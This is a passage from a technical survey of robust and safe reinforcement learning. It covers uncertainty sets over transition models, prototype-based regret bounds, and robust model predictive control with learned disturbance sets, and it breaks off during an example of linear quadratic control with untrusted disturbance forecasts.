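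$$\beta(s,a) = \frac{\big(\overline{Q}(s,a) - \underline{V}(s)\big)^2}{2\big(\overline{Q}(s,a) - \underline{Q}(s,a)\big)}$$

This weight is the expected improvement over $\underline{V}(s)$ if the action's value is equally likely to be anywhere between its bounds. It is 1 for the action with bounds [4, 6] and 1.125 for the one with bounds [3, 7], so the learner explores the less certain action slightly more often, although both intervals have the same midpoint. The bounds do not justify assuming that all values between them are equally likely, but a poor choice of weights only slows learning.

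Van Hulst and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this kind of exploration reaches the optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the learner visits every state infinitely often and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The usual proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, but here it can skip the actions that the bounds rule out. It still needs sensible starting estimates, because an action with a true value in [1, 3] and a starting estimate of 10 would look best until the learner tried it. BUMEX avoids this by starting every estimate within its bounds.

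Visiting every state is easy in a simulator that can restart anywhere, but much harder on a real machine. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how much time the bounds save. Learning is guaranteed to converge in finite time if every transition is either deterministic or already known exactly, because one visit is then enough to determine each unknown transition.

Data can tighten the bounds too. When computing the lower bound, the second version of BUMEX adds a penalty to the minimization over $P$:

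$$\min_{P} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \underline{V}(s') + \lambda\, D(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) \Big\}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the observed frequency of each next state, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the number of visits. The upper bound uses a maximization and subtracts the same penalty. With enough data, the solution to both optimizations must be the observed frequencies, and the two bounds meet at $Q^*$.

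Before that point, the tightened bounds have no guarantee, as van Hulst and colleagues acknowledge, so the learner may drop the best action. Their convergence theorem for this version therefore requires the learner to keep trying actions that look inferior but are still uncertain. In the experiments they set the weight for such actions to zero, so the theorem does not cover the faster version as tested.

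The order of the arguments in the divergence adds to the risk because, as with the $D(p\,\|\,q)$ sets for storms, a next state that has not yet occurred gets probability zero. Taken literally, both bounds treat the transition as deterministic after a single visit. If an action has three equally likely outcomes, there is a 38% chance that at least one has not occurred after five visits. Smoothing the counts or reversing the divergence would fix this.

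### Results on three benchmarks

Van Hulst and colleagues compared BUMEX with four other methods: ordinary Q-learning, two methods that favour actions with optimistic value estimates, and posterior sampling, which plans with a model drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs. They ran each method 100 times.

In Frozen Lake, the learner crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes and earns 1 for reaching the goal. Each move goes in the intended direction or to one of the two sides, with probability 1/3 each. BUMEX was given the map and the set of impossible transitions, and allowed every other transition probability to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It found the optimal policy quickly and consistently within a budget of 5,000 episodes, even when it computed the bounds only once, at the start. It found the policy even faster when it updated the bounds with data every 100 episodes.

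The elimination test probably contributed little to the early lead. No move has the goal as its only possible outcome, so under the worst model the learner never reaches it. If the reward comes only on arrival, every lower bound starts at zero and the test cannot eliminate anything. The weights help little more, since three of the four moves can slip in the best direction and so have the same upper bound. The lead more likely came from the starting estimates, which can already be higher near the goal because the upper bounds are higher there.

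The second task was to balance a pole on a cart, with known equations of motion but an unknown mass. To build the set, van Hulst and colleagues computed a transition table for each possible mass and took the lowest and highest value of every entry. This method is simple, but the resulting ranges also allow tables that no single mass could produce. BUMEX again learned fastest, although updating the bounds with data helped less in this larger problem. In the third task, a taxi had to pick up and deliver passengers on a grid with unknown walls and rewards. BUMEX learned very quickly once it had found the rewards.

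The evidence is a set of learning curves, with no count of the episodes saved. The rival methods, as described, started without the map or the equations. The tests therefore show that this prior knowledge is valuable, but not how much BUMEX's particular way of using it adds.

### A short list of prototypes

A designer may have a few complete models instead of a range for every probability. For example, a hospital planning breast cancer screening could have its own records, a national institute's model and an international meta-analysis, each leading to a different schedule. Sun, Qi and Shen (*Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, 2025) assume that the true kernel is one of a finite list of such models, called prototypes. Their learner acts in episodes of $L$ steps. Each step has its own set of possible states, called a layer, and each layer has its own list of prototypes.

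Before each episode, the learner finds the state-action pair it has tried most often in each layer. It drops every prototype whose probabilities at those pairs are too far from the observed frequencies, with a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. It then computes the robust policy for the remaining prototypes and follows it for one episode. With high probability, the true prototype is never dropped, so the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's actual value.

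The margin is cautious. Suppose a move succeeds 60% of the time, but the probability under a prototype is 35%. With 8 steps per episode, 2,000 episodes, four states in the next layer and a 5% chance of error, the learner needs about 880 visits to drop that prototype.

The main result concerns regret, the total reward lost over $T$ episodes compared with always following the best policy for the true kernel. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

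$$\text{regret} \le \kappa L^2 \sqrt{4\,T S A \ln(3LT/\delta)}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The constant $\kappa$ comes from an extra assumption that if a prototype is close to the truth for one state and action, its error elsewhere in the same layer is at most $\kappa$ times as large.

Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had obtained such a bound for online robust MDPs, and that doing so is notoriously difficult in general. One reason is that a robust learner may never gather the data it needs. The robust operator from the first section services the machine every day and so never learns $p$. If running the machine is actually better, the operator's regret grows linearly with time. Optimistic methods avoid this problem by trying any action that might be good, but they offer no protection while they learn.

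Prototypes can make the safe action informative. Suppose there are only two kinds of bearing: good ones, with $p = 0.05$ and wear visible at 10% of services, and bad ones, with $p = 0.15$ and wear visible at 40%. An operator who services every day will soon know which kind the machine has, and can start running it if the bearings are good. The assumption about $\kappa$ guarantees such a link between servicing and running because it rules out prototypes that are identical for servicing but differ for running.

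The bound is numerically very loose. Sun and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 states, 2 actions and 8 steps per episode. For a problem of this size, the bound stays above the largest possible loss until roughly 190,000 episodes, even with $\kappa = 1$ and a 5% chance of error. The method did much better in simulation than the bound guarantees. With four prototypes that satisfied the assumption, the prototype methods learned much faster than UCBVI, a standard optimistic method that ignores prototypes, and the robust version did best at the start. With four random prototypes that could violate the assumption, the robust version led for the first 2,000 episodes. With ten random prototypes, its lead over UCBVI lasted about 400 episodes, and UCBVI was slightly ahead after 2,000.

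A non-robust variant, which follows the best policy for the prototype nearest to the data, has the same regret guarantee, but its results fluctuated more. Robustness matters here mainly in the early episodes, when several prototypes still fit the data.

### Giving the candidates probabilities

Both methods so far treat every model in the set as equally admissible. A Bayesian designer instead assigns each possible kernel a prior probability and updates these probabilities with data to obtain a posterior. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) builds uncertainty sets from the posterior for problems where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot experiment.

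In one of their examples, an action leads to one of three states, and in ten observations it led to them 3, 2 and 5 times. The third state is worth 1 and the others 0. The true average value is 0.5, and the designer wants a lower bound on it that holds with 90% confidence.

A standard region that makes no assumption about the kernel contains every distribution whose summed absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most $\sqrt{(2/n)\log(2^S/\delta)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $S$ is the number of next states. Here this radius is 0.94, and the worst average in the region is 0.03. A Bayesian with a uniform prior can use the smallest region of the same shape that is centered on the posterior mean and contains 90% of the posterior probability. Its radius is about 0.5, and its worst average is about 0.21.

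Petrik and Russell point out that even this is too cautious. A region that contains the true kernel protects the estimate for every possible assignment of values to the states, but the designer needs protection only for the values the robust policy produces. If these values are 0, 0 and 1, it is enough to use the 10th percentile of the posterior probability of the third state, which is 0.29.

Because the values and the set depend on each other, the RSVF algorithm starts with a guess at the values, builds a small set that is safe for them, and solves the robust problem. If the set is not safe for the new values, RSVF enlarges it to cover them as well and solves the problem again. This loop may never end, in which case the designer can use the larger Bayesian region instead.

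Petrik and Russell tested this at 95% confidence on a single update with five next states. The standard and Bayesian regions never gave an estimate that was too high, while RSVF did so about 5% of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, one of which involved controlling a growing animal population, none of the methods overestimated the return. RSVF's estimates were the tightest in these problems, but evidently still more conservative than necessary.

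A designer can also keep the probabilities and limit how far an opponent may change them. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) start with a belief over a finite list of parameter settings. They judge a plan by its conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the belief. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it becomes the worst case.

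Suppose an operator believes with probability 0.6 that $p = 0.05$ and with probability 0.4 that $p = 0.15$. A day of running is worth 7 if $p = 0.05$ and 1 if $p = 0.15$, so it is worth 4.6 on average. The worst half of the belief contains the full 0.4 probability of $p = 0.15$ and 0.1 of the probability of $p = 0.05$, and its average is 2.2. An operator with $\alpha = 0.5$ services the machine, and one with $\alpha$ above 0.6 runs it.

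That calculation covers a single day. Sharma and colleagues plan over several steps and account for what the learner will find out along the way, so an early action can be worth taking for the information it provides. They simulated a patient with 20 levels of health, three treatments and 15 possible patterns of response. The belief gave one pattern a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.0536. Planning for the average did best when patients really followed these probabilities, but its results worsened rapidly when they did not. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which can concentrate on about the four worst patterns, the plan was less sensitive to this mismatch but performed worse under the original belief. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it gained some robustness and performed only slightly worse under that belief. The search covered only four steps.

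### Exploring only where every candidate is safe

In the methods above, a bad action lowers the reward. When it could also wreck the equipment, the set of candidate models has to restrict exploration more tightly. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, consider a deterministic system whose uncertain model lists several possible next states for each state and action. Their safety guarantee requires the model to be well-calibrated, meaning that the true next state is always on the list.

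The learner first computes the feasible zone, the states and actions from which it can stay within the safety limits forever, whichever listed outcomes occur, and explores only there. Because the system is deterministic, one observation reduces a list to a single state. To shorten the lists outside the zone, where the learner has no data, Yang and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outcome can change with the state and action. If the constant is 2 and two state-action pairs are a distance of 1 apart, their next states can be at most 2 apart, so the learner can delete any outcome that breaks this limit. Shorter lists enlarge the zone, so the learner can collect new data, and the process repeats until neither the lists nor the zone changes.

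Exploration never violated a safety limit in the three simulated tasks. The learner found all of the zone that would be safe under the true model for a simple moving mass, 96% of it for a steered vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum.

The results depend heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. Its true value for the moving mass was 1.73. The learner still found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00. The learner also needed exact knowledge of the dynamics near the resting point. Without that knowledge, it found 0.04% of the zone.

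### When the true model is missing

More data help less when the true model is not among the candidates. In the example of the engineer's false cap, $p$ is really 0.15. BUMEX uses data to move its bounds towards the observed frequency, but only within the candidate set, so both bounds converge to the values for $p = 0.11$, which are 34 for running and 33.6 for servicing. The true values are 28 and 30. Each time BUMEX updates its bounds, it also moves any estimate outside them back inside, which overwrites correct estimates the learner has formed from experience. The bounds end up narrow but wrong, and the operator runs the machine even though servicing it has the higher true value.

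Sun and colleagues note that too short a list of prototypes may not contain the true kernel, while a longer one slows learning. If the true kernel is missing, every prototype eventually fails the test as the margin shrinks, and the empty list serves as a warning. But under their rule, separating a breakdown probability of 0.15 from a prototype of 0.11 takes about 17,500 days of running, or nearly 50 years. An ordinary significance test would usually detect the difference within several hundred days, so a separate check of the model is worthwhile even if it is too weak to support the regret bound.

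A Bayesian set can recover from a wrong prior if the prior gives some probability to every kernel, as a uniform prior does. Priors with more structure are riskier. If the designer wrongly assumes that a population grows exponentially, more data shrink the set around the best-fitting exponential model. Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the prior in their tests of a single update, so the low error rates in those tests don't show how well the method works when the prior is wrong. The method of Sharma and colleagues protects against wrong probabilities for the 15 listed response patterns, but not against a pattern missing from the list, because the opponent can only reweight the listed ones.

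Yang and colleagues show that a learner can explore safely even when the true outcome is missing from its list, as long as the worst listed outcome is at least as dangerous as the true one. Nobody can check this condition everywhere without knowing the true dynamics. They recommend starting with a high Lipschitz constant and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. These two instructions can conflict, because a constant that is too low also makes exploration look successful by removing true outcomes along with false ones.

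## A predictive controller whose uncertainty set is tuned by reinforcement learning

BUMEX keeps to its candidate set even when the data contradict it. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, instead require their set of possible disturbances to grow whenever an observation falls outside it. They consider systems with continuous states, such as a position or a pressure, and limits that the state should never cross. Their controller plans several steps ahead with a linear model and allows for any disturbance in the set at every step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shape of this set and the objective that the controller minimizes. The controller doesn't use forecasts of particular disturbances.

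### Leaving room for error in a plan

Ordinary MPC can plan a path that runs exactly along a limit, where even the smallest disturbance may push the system over it. Robust MPC plans for every disturbance in a given set. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the common tube-based version, in which the controller plans with the nominal model but under tightened limits. A feedback rule keeps the true state inside a bounded region around the plan, called the tube. If the plan respects the tightened limits and the true state stays in the tube, the true state respects the original limits.

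Suppose a state $s$ must stay between −1 and 1 and moves according to $s' = s + a + w$, where $a$ is the action and the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.1 in size. Let $e$ be the gap between the true state and the planned one. If the controller simply carried out the planned actions, the gap could grow by 0.1 per step and use up the whole limit after ten steps. If it also corrects half of the gap at every step, the gap follows

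$$e' = 0.5e + w$$

The largest possible gap is then 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and never exceeds $0.1/(1-0.5) = 0.2$. The plan therefore has to stay within 0.9 at the first step, 0.85 at the second and 0.8 in the long run. The corrections use up to 0.1 of the available control, so the plan also needs a tighter limit on the action.

Zanon and Gros do the same calculation for systems with several states. Their nominal model is $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + b$, where $x_k$ and $u_k$ are the planned state and action, and a matrix $K$ describes the feedback. They write the original limits as $Cs + Da + \bar c \le 0$. For limit $i$ at step $k$ of the plan, the required tightening is

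$$d_{i,k} = \max_{w_0,\dots,w_{k-1} \in W} \; (C-DK)_i \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (A-BK)^j w_j$$

Here $W$ is the disturbance set. The sum is the error that $k$ disturbances can build up, and the maximum is the furthest that error can push the system toward that limit. If $W$ has flat sides, each maximum is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly.

Zanon and Gros also require the plan's last state to lie in a terminal set, from which a fixed feedback rule can keep the system within its limits forever, whatever disturbances in $W$ occur. At each later step, the controller can therefore reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one step of the feedback rule. If the first planning problem has a solution, so does every later one, as long as $W$ contains every disturbance that occurs and the settings stay fixed.

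### The planning problem as value function and policy

Deep reinforcement learning usually represents values and policies with neural networks. Zanon and Gros use the planning problem itself. In this literature, the Q-value is an expected cost, so lower is better:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \min_{u,\,x} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k \ell_\theta(x_k,u_k) + \gamma^N F_\theta(x_N)$$

The minimum is over plans that start in state $s$ with action $a$, follow the linear model, stay within the tightened limits and end in the terminal set. The function $\ell_\theta$ is the cost of one step, and $F_\theta$ stands for all costs beyond the horizon of $N$ steps. Solving the problem with the first action fixed gives that action's Q-value. If the first action is optimized too, the minimum is the value of the state, $V_\theta(s)$, and the minimizing first action is the policy's action in $s$. The parameters $\theta$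 can include the cost weights, the linear model, the feedback matrix $K$ and the sides of $W$.

Q-learning then compares the predicted cost with experience. Suppose the planning problem gave an action a total cost of 12, but the cost incurred plus the discounted value of the next state is 10. The learner changes $\theta$ to reduce the square of this difference.

The learner needs the derivative of the optimal cost with respect to $\theta$. Once the planning problem has been solved, this takes little extra computation, because the solver also returns a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, the rate at which the optimal cost would fall if that limit were loosened slightly. A limit that does not restrict the current plan has a multiplier of zero. Changing the sides of $W$ affects the predicted cost only through limits with positive multipliers, so the learner reshapes the set only when the tightening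 interferes with the task.

In earlier work, Gros and Zanon proved that an MPC scheme with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce the optimal policy even if its model is wrong, because the learned cost can compensate for the model's errors. With a disturbance set of limited complexity, this holds only for states where the robust problem has a solution. In practice, parametrizations are rarely rich enough to reproduce the optimal policy, and Q-learning then finds the parameters that best predict costs, which may not be the ones that minimize them. Policy-gradient methods minimize the cost directly, but restricting exploration to safe actions biases their gradient estimates.

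### Keeping every observed transition in the set

A learner free to choose any $W$ could shrink it to nothing, and the tightening would disappear. Zanon and Gros therefore impose what they call the safe-design constraint, under which the predicted set of next states must contain every transition seen so far. After each step, the controller computes the part of the transition that the linear model missed:

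$$w_k = s_{k+1} - (As_k + Ba_k + b)$$

If the set is defined by $Mw \le m$, every recorded $w_k$ must satisfy $Mw_k \le m$. Each learning step minimizes the prediction error subject to this constraint.

In the one-dimensional example, a single observed disturbance of 0.15 forces the set to grow from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.1, 0.15]. The error can now reach $0.15/(1-0.5) = 0.3$, so the plan's upper limit falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The lower limit stays at −0.8 because no disturbance has fallen below −0.1.

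A controller that runs many times per second collects a huge number of such records, but it can discard most of them. A flat-sided convex set contains all the recorded disturbances exactly when it contains their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, so the controller needs to keep only the hull's corners. A small linear program checks whether a new disturbance lies inside the hull. Discarding records works only if $A$ and $B$ stay fixed. If learning changed them, every past $w_k$ would change by an amount that depends on the state and action at the time, and the controller would need the full record to recompute the disturbances.

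The hull is the least conservative set that satisfies the constraint, but it tends to have so many sides that the tightening is slow to compute. Zanon and Gros use a simpler shape and learn where it should fit closely. Conventional set-membership identification, which also fits a set around observed data, typically picks the set with the smallest volume. A slightly larger set can be better for a given task if it fits tightly on the side that pushes the system towards the limit it operates near.

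To explore, the controller adds a random linear term to its objective, which favours a different first action, and solves the same constrained problem, so exploration stays within the same limits. Every transition reveals a disturbance whichever action the controller takes, so unlike the machine's operator, it keeps learning even when it is cautious, provided that disturbances do not depend on the action.

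When a new disturbance falls outside the set, the controller immediately moves the violated sides outwards. The tighter limits may leave it without any feasible plan, so Zanon and Gros allow the plan to exceed them at a high penalty. The guarantee lapses until a feasible plan exists again, which they expect to happen quickly. A faulty sensor reading is a more lasting problem because the constraint retains every past reading. In the example, one false reading of 0.5 would put the largest error at 1 and keep the plan at or below 0 from then on.

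### Two simulated systems

The first test system has a position and a velocity, both limited to between −1 and 1. The controller planned 20 steps ahead and ran for 200 steps. The true disturbance set was a regular octagon, and the learner had to approximate it with a four-sided shape. The target position was −1 until step 25, 1 until step 120, and then −1 again. Both targets lie on a limit, so how much the controller tightens the limits determines how close the system can get to the targets.

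The learner first trimmed a conservative initial set to fit the octagon's bottom-left corner. After the target moved, it changed the set little until the tightened upper limit on position began to restrict the plan at step 34. It then refitted the top-right part of the set, which reduced the long-run tightening of that limit by about 0.019, less than 2% of the distance from the centre to the limit. This confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but the gain is small.

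In another run, the learner also adjusted $K$, which reduced the tightening and improved performance, though Zanon and Gros give no figure. $K$ matters in the one-dimensional example because correcting the whole gap at each step instead of half would halve the largest error to 0.1 and leave the largest correction at 0.1.

The second system is a standard model of an industrial evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off part of it. The concentration had to stay between 25 and 100 and the pressure between 40 and 80. The feed's concentration and temperature each varied randomly by up to 10%, and its flow by up to 5%. Without disturbances, the cheapest steady operation has a concentration of 25, again on a limit. Zanon and Gros linearized the model around this point and centred the terminal set at a safer concentration of 29.

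After 10,000 steps, the learned parameters had stopped changing. The disturbance set had grown, but it fitted one corner better. Together with the new $K$, this allowed the terminal set to move towards the cheapest operating point. The larger uncertainty set therefore made the controller less conservative near that point. Zanon and Gros do not report how much money this saved, so the example does not show whether the extra computation is worthwhile. In their partly optimized code, recomputing the tightening took about twice as long as solving the planning problem.

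### What finite data cannot certify

The guarantee holds only if $W$ contains all future disturbances. Zanon and Gros call it a "fundamental limitation" that no finite dataset can make this certain for a bounded set without added assumptions about the system. Suppose a disturbance of 0.15 occurs on average once in 10,000 steps and all others are below 0.1. There is about a 90% chance that a record of 1,000 steps misses it, but about a 63% chance that it occurs at least once in the next 10,000 steps.

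Their safety theorem accounts for this. If $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that the set covers every possible disturbance, the probability of ever violating a limit is at most $1-\eta$. But $\eta$ is generally hard to compute. Physical knowledge can help, for example if a valve cannot deliver more than its full flow, although such a bound can be as wrong as the engineer's cap.

The risk is easier to bound for the next observation alone. Data are exchangeable if every order of the same observations is equally probable. After 99 exchangeable disturbances, the 100th has a 1% chance of being the largest so far and a 1% chance of being the smallest. The risk is higher in several dimensions. In the first simulation, the hull of the observed disturbances had 28 sides, so 28 corners, and each corner lies outside the hull of all the other points. If the 200 steps were the only data, a new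 disturbance would fall outside the hull about 14% of the time. The four-sided set is larger, so fewer disturbances would fall outside it, but the fact that a set contains every disturbance seen so far is evidently weak evidence that it is safe.

Conformal prediction generalizes this kind of counting. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the largest model error in each run of a controller. With 99 recorded runs, there is at least a 90% probability that the largest error in a new run will not exceed the 90th smallest of the recorded values, whatever the distribution of errors. A 99% bound requires at least 99 runs.

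The bound requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Using it as a safety margin can violate this requirement, because a new margin changes the controller, which changes the states the system visits and the model errors that occur there. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which adding the margin makes a safe controller unsafe. A quantity $x$ has to stay above zero. The model is $\dot x = u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ and $u$ is the control, while the true system follows $\dot x = -(1+x)u$. A controller that always applies $u = -0.3$ is safe in every run, and its 90% error bound over two units of time is about 1.34. A new controller with this margin applies a positive control of at least 0.84 as long as $x$ is between 0 and 1. This raises $x$ in the model but drives it below zero in every run of the true system. The example is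 extreme because the model has the direction of the control backwards, but the problem can arise whenever the error depends on what the controller does.

The proposed fix is to change the margin gradually, collect new runs after each change, and include in each update an allowance for how much the new policy could increase the error. Suppose changing the margin by 1 can raise the error by at most 0.25. If the current margin is 1 and the latest runs give a bound of 0.5, the next margin is 0.6, since $0.5 + 0.25 \times (1-0.6) = 0.6$. The guarantee no longer assumes unchanged data, but it now depends on the factor of 0.25, which comes from assumed limits on how fast the unknown dynamics can vary. This factor grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the convergence proof requires it to be below one third.

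Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, predict constraint violations instead of estimating the disturbances. After each episode of a repeated task, they record the controller's parameters and the largest violation, which is negative if the system stayed within its limits. A Gaussian process then predicts the violation for untried parameters. For 90% confidence, the prediction plus 1.28 standard deviations must not exceed zero. A prediction of −0.1 passes this test with a standard deviation of 0.05 but fails with one of 0.1.

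They tested this on a simulated drone flying through gusts, with eight model parameters that were all wrong by about 20%. The learner could adjust two of them and a safety margin. Over 50 episodes, the two versions of the method had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than Q-learning that only penalized violations. When no parameters pass the safety test, the learner lowers the required confidence. This happened mostly at the start, when the Gaussian process had little data. The method assumes that safety depends only on the parameters, so it suits tasks that repeat under the same conditions.

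### Fixed sets, learned sets and penalties

In ordinary robust MPC, an engineer identifies the disturbance set beforehand and keeps it fixed. If that set is correct, the guarantee is as strong as the one Zanon and Gros offer, and the controller doesn't need to learn during operation. Their method is more useful when the set is uncertain or the task changes, because it widens the set after an unexpected disturbance and fits it to the limits that currently matter. Their simulations do not directly compare the method's total cost with that of a well-chosen fixed set.

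The set can also be updated without reinforcement learning. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns an unknown disturbance set from data at each time step. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data* (2026) constructs the tightened limits directly from noisy data, for systems whose linear dynamics change with a parameter. These methods aim to make the set accurate, while Zanon and Gros also ask which inaccuracies matter for the task.

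*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) calibrates a separate margin for each step of the plan from observed multi-step prediction errors, instead of using an uncertainty set. This can be much less conservative. In the one-dimensional example, the error only approaches 0.2 after a run of large disturbances in the same direction. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.067 and exceeds 0.13 less than 2% of the time. A plan limit of 0.87 would then usually be enough, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

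A simpler alternative is to penalize violations and let the learner find out how to avoid them. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: guaranteed, guaranteed with a certain probability, and merely encouraged. Penalties only encourage safety. If running closer to a limit saves 0.01 per step and causes a violation once in 10,000 steps, a penalty below 100 makes the risk worth taking. Even with a higher penalty, the learner needs about 10,000 steps on average to see its first violation, and it learns from that violation only after the damage is done. The controller of Zanon and Gros uses penalties only when it has no feasible plan.

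*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison. A reinforcement learner proposes an action, and a tube-based planner changes it as little as possible to keep the system safe. The planner uses five small neural networks instead of a linear model and computes a tube for each. An action passes only if all five tubes stay within the limits. The networks start from 8,000 samples recorded under a safe but poor controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second.

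Across four simulated tasks, the method generally had far fewer violations than five others that penalize or constrain violations in different ways, although one matched it on a drone. Its final reward was somewhat lower than that of the best penalty method. Adding prior knowledge in the form of a physical model cut violations roughly another tenfold without lowering the reward, even with the model's parameters wrong by 20%. Violations fell to zero for a pendulum and almost to zero for the drone.

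The method's guarantee holds only if the tubes contain the real trajectories, which nobody can verify in regions without data. Computation is also a constraint. The networks had at most 20 neurons per hidden layer, and in the worst run on a two-jointed arm, the planner found no solution in about 39% of the steps.

### Nonlinear systems and learned long-term costs

The main weakness of Zanon and Gros's controller is its fixed linear model, which Gronauer and colleagues avoid. On a nonlinear system, everything the linear model misses counts as a disturbance. Suppose the true system in the one-dimensional example has an extra term of $0.05s^2$. Near the limits, this term adds as much as 0.05 to the disturbance, so the set has to be [−0.1, 0.15] and the plan's upper limit drops to 0.7. The controller applies this margin everywhere, although the extra term is negligible near zero.

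Nonlinearity also makes old data less reliable. If the system has only operated between −0.5 and 0.5, the extra term has added at most 0.0125, and all recorded disturbances are below 0.113. Moving the target to 0.9 can produce disturbances of about 0.14. The set was consistent with all the data but too small for the new task, much as the conformal margin failed after the controller changed. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that strong nonlinearity can compromise performance and safety. Airaldi and colleagues add that a fixed model prevents the learner from correcting its predictions and can leave it with a suboptimal policy.

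The linear controller worked on their nonlinear evaporator, so the approach can work around a steady operating point. For robots that must follow widely varying paths, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, reward a policy for making nearby trajectories converge under a learned nonlinear model. This addresses path-following accuracy but does not replace hard limits on the state.

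According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, which Gros co-wrote, MPC suits systems with scarce data and a model that is easy to optimize, while reinforcement learning suits systems with plentiful training data. The survey classifies combinations of the two by whether MPC provides examples for training a policy, acts as part of the policy, or computes values. Zanon and Gros's planning problem both acts as part of the policy and computes values. The survey also describes MPC's safety guarantee as relative to a particular model of the environment, which is the condition that the safe-design constraint is meant to meet using data.

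Another option is to learn only the cost beyond the planning horizon. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, fit a Gaussian process to the costs observed in simulated runs with random disturbances. Their controller plans a few steps ahead with a nonlinear model and adds to each plan's cost the predicted long-term cost of its final state, plus three standard deviations to discourage plans that end in poorly explored states. On a simulated chemical reactor, this reduced the squared tracking error by 80.52% on average over five random seeds, compared with MPC using the same model and horizon.

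The comparison MPC had no terminal cost, so the figure shows how much long-term costs matter on this problem rather than how the method compares with a carefully designed controller. The evidence for the three standard deviations is also mixed, because performance improved more steadily with them than without, but only the runs that used them rejected new policies that performed worse.

Li and Lee's planner enforces its limits on predictions that leave out disturbances, so it does not guarantee that the real reactor stays within them. More simulated runs would also reduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the learned cost, even if the simulator were wrong. Tightening the limits would address the disturbances, but would again require a set that contains the difference between the simulator and the real plant.

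## Linear control with disturbance forecasts that may be wrong

Robust MPC is designed to handle every disturbance in a set, but it does not use forecasts of which one will occur. A correct forecast can greatly improve control, but a wrong one can make it worse, and many forecasts now come from neural networks that give no estimate of their error. In *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) study how heavily a controller should rely on such forecasts. They assume the system is linear and perfectly known, so only the disturbances are uncertain.

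### Feedback and forecast

Linear quadratic control is the standard problem of keeping a linear system close to a target at low cost. The state $x_t$ is the deviation from the target, $u_t$ is the action, and $w_t$ is a disturbance that the controller observes only after acting:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

The total cost over $T$ steps is

$$x_T^\top P x_T + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(u_t^\top R u_t + x_t^\top Q x_t\right)$$

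The matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight deviations and control effort, respectively, in the cost. The matrix $P$ comes from the Bellman equation for this problem, and $x^\top P x$ is the minimum future cost from state $x$ if no further disturbance occurs.

Given forecasts $\hat w_t, \hat w_{t+1}, \dots$, the controller of Li and colleagues takes the action

$$u_t = -Kx_t \;-\; \lambda\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top v_t, \qquad v_t = P\,\hat w_t + F^\top v_{t+1}$$

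The first term is feedback, which corrects the current deviation. On its own, it is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the classical solution without forecasts. The second term counteracts the disturbances that the forecasts predict. The vector $v_t$ combines these forecasts and is computed backwards from $v_T = 0$ at the end of the run. Each step back multiplies by the transpose of $F = A-BK$, the matrix that describes how a deviation shrinks from one step to the next under feedback, so distant disturbances get less weight. The trust parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, scales only the forecast term. At $\lambda = 1$ the action is optimal if the forecasts are correct, and at $\lambda = 0$ the controller ignores them.

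If all four matrices equal 1, the equation for $P$ reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P = 1.618$, $K = 0.618$ and $F = 0.382$. At full trust, a disturbance of 1 forecast for the current step changes the action by −0.618. The same disturbance forecast for five steps later changes it by only −0.005.

Suppose the system starts at 0 and the forecast is a disturbance of 1 now and nothing afterwards. A controller that fully trusts the forecast applies −0.618, which adds $0.618^2 = 0.382$ to the cost. If the disturbance comes, the next state is 0.382 and the remaining cost is $1.618 \times 0.382^2 = 0.236$, for a total of 0.618. If it does not come, the controller has pushed the system away from its target, and the total cost is 1.

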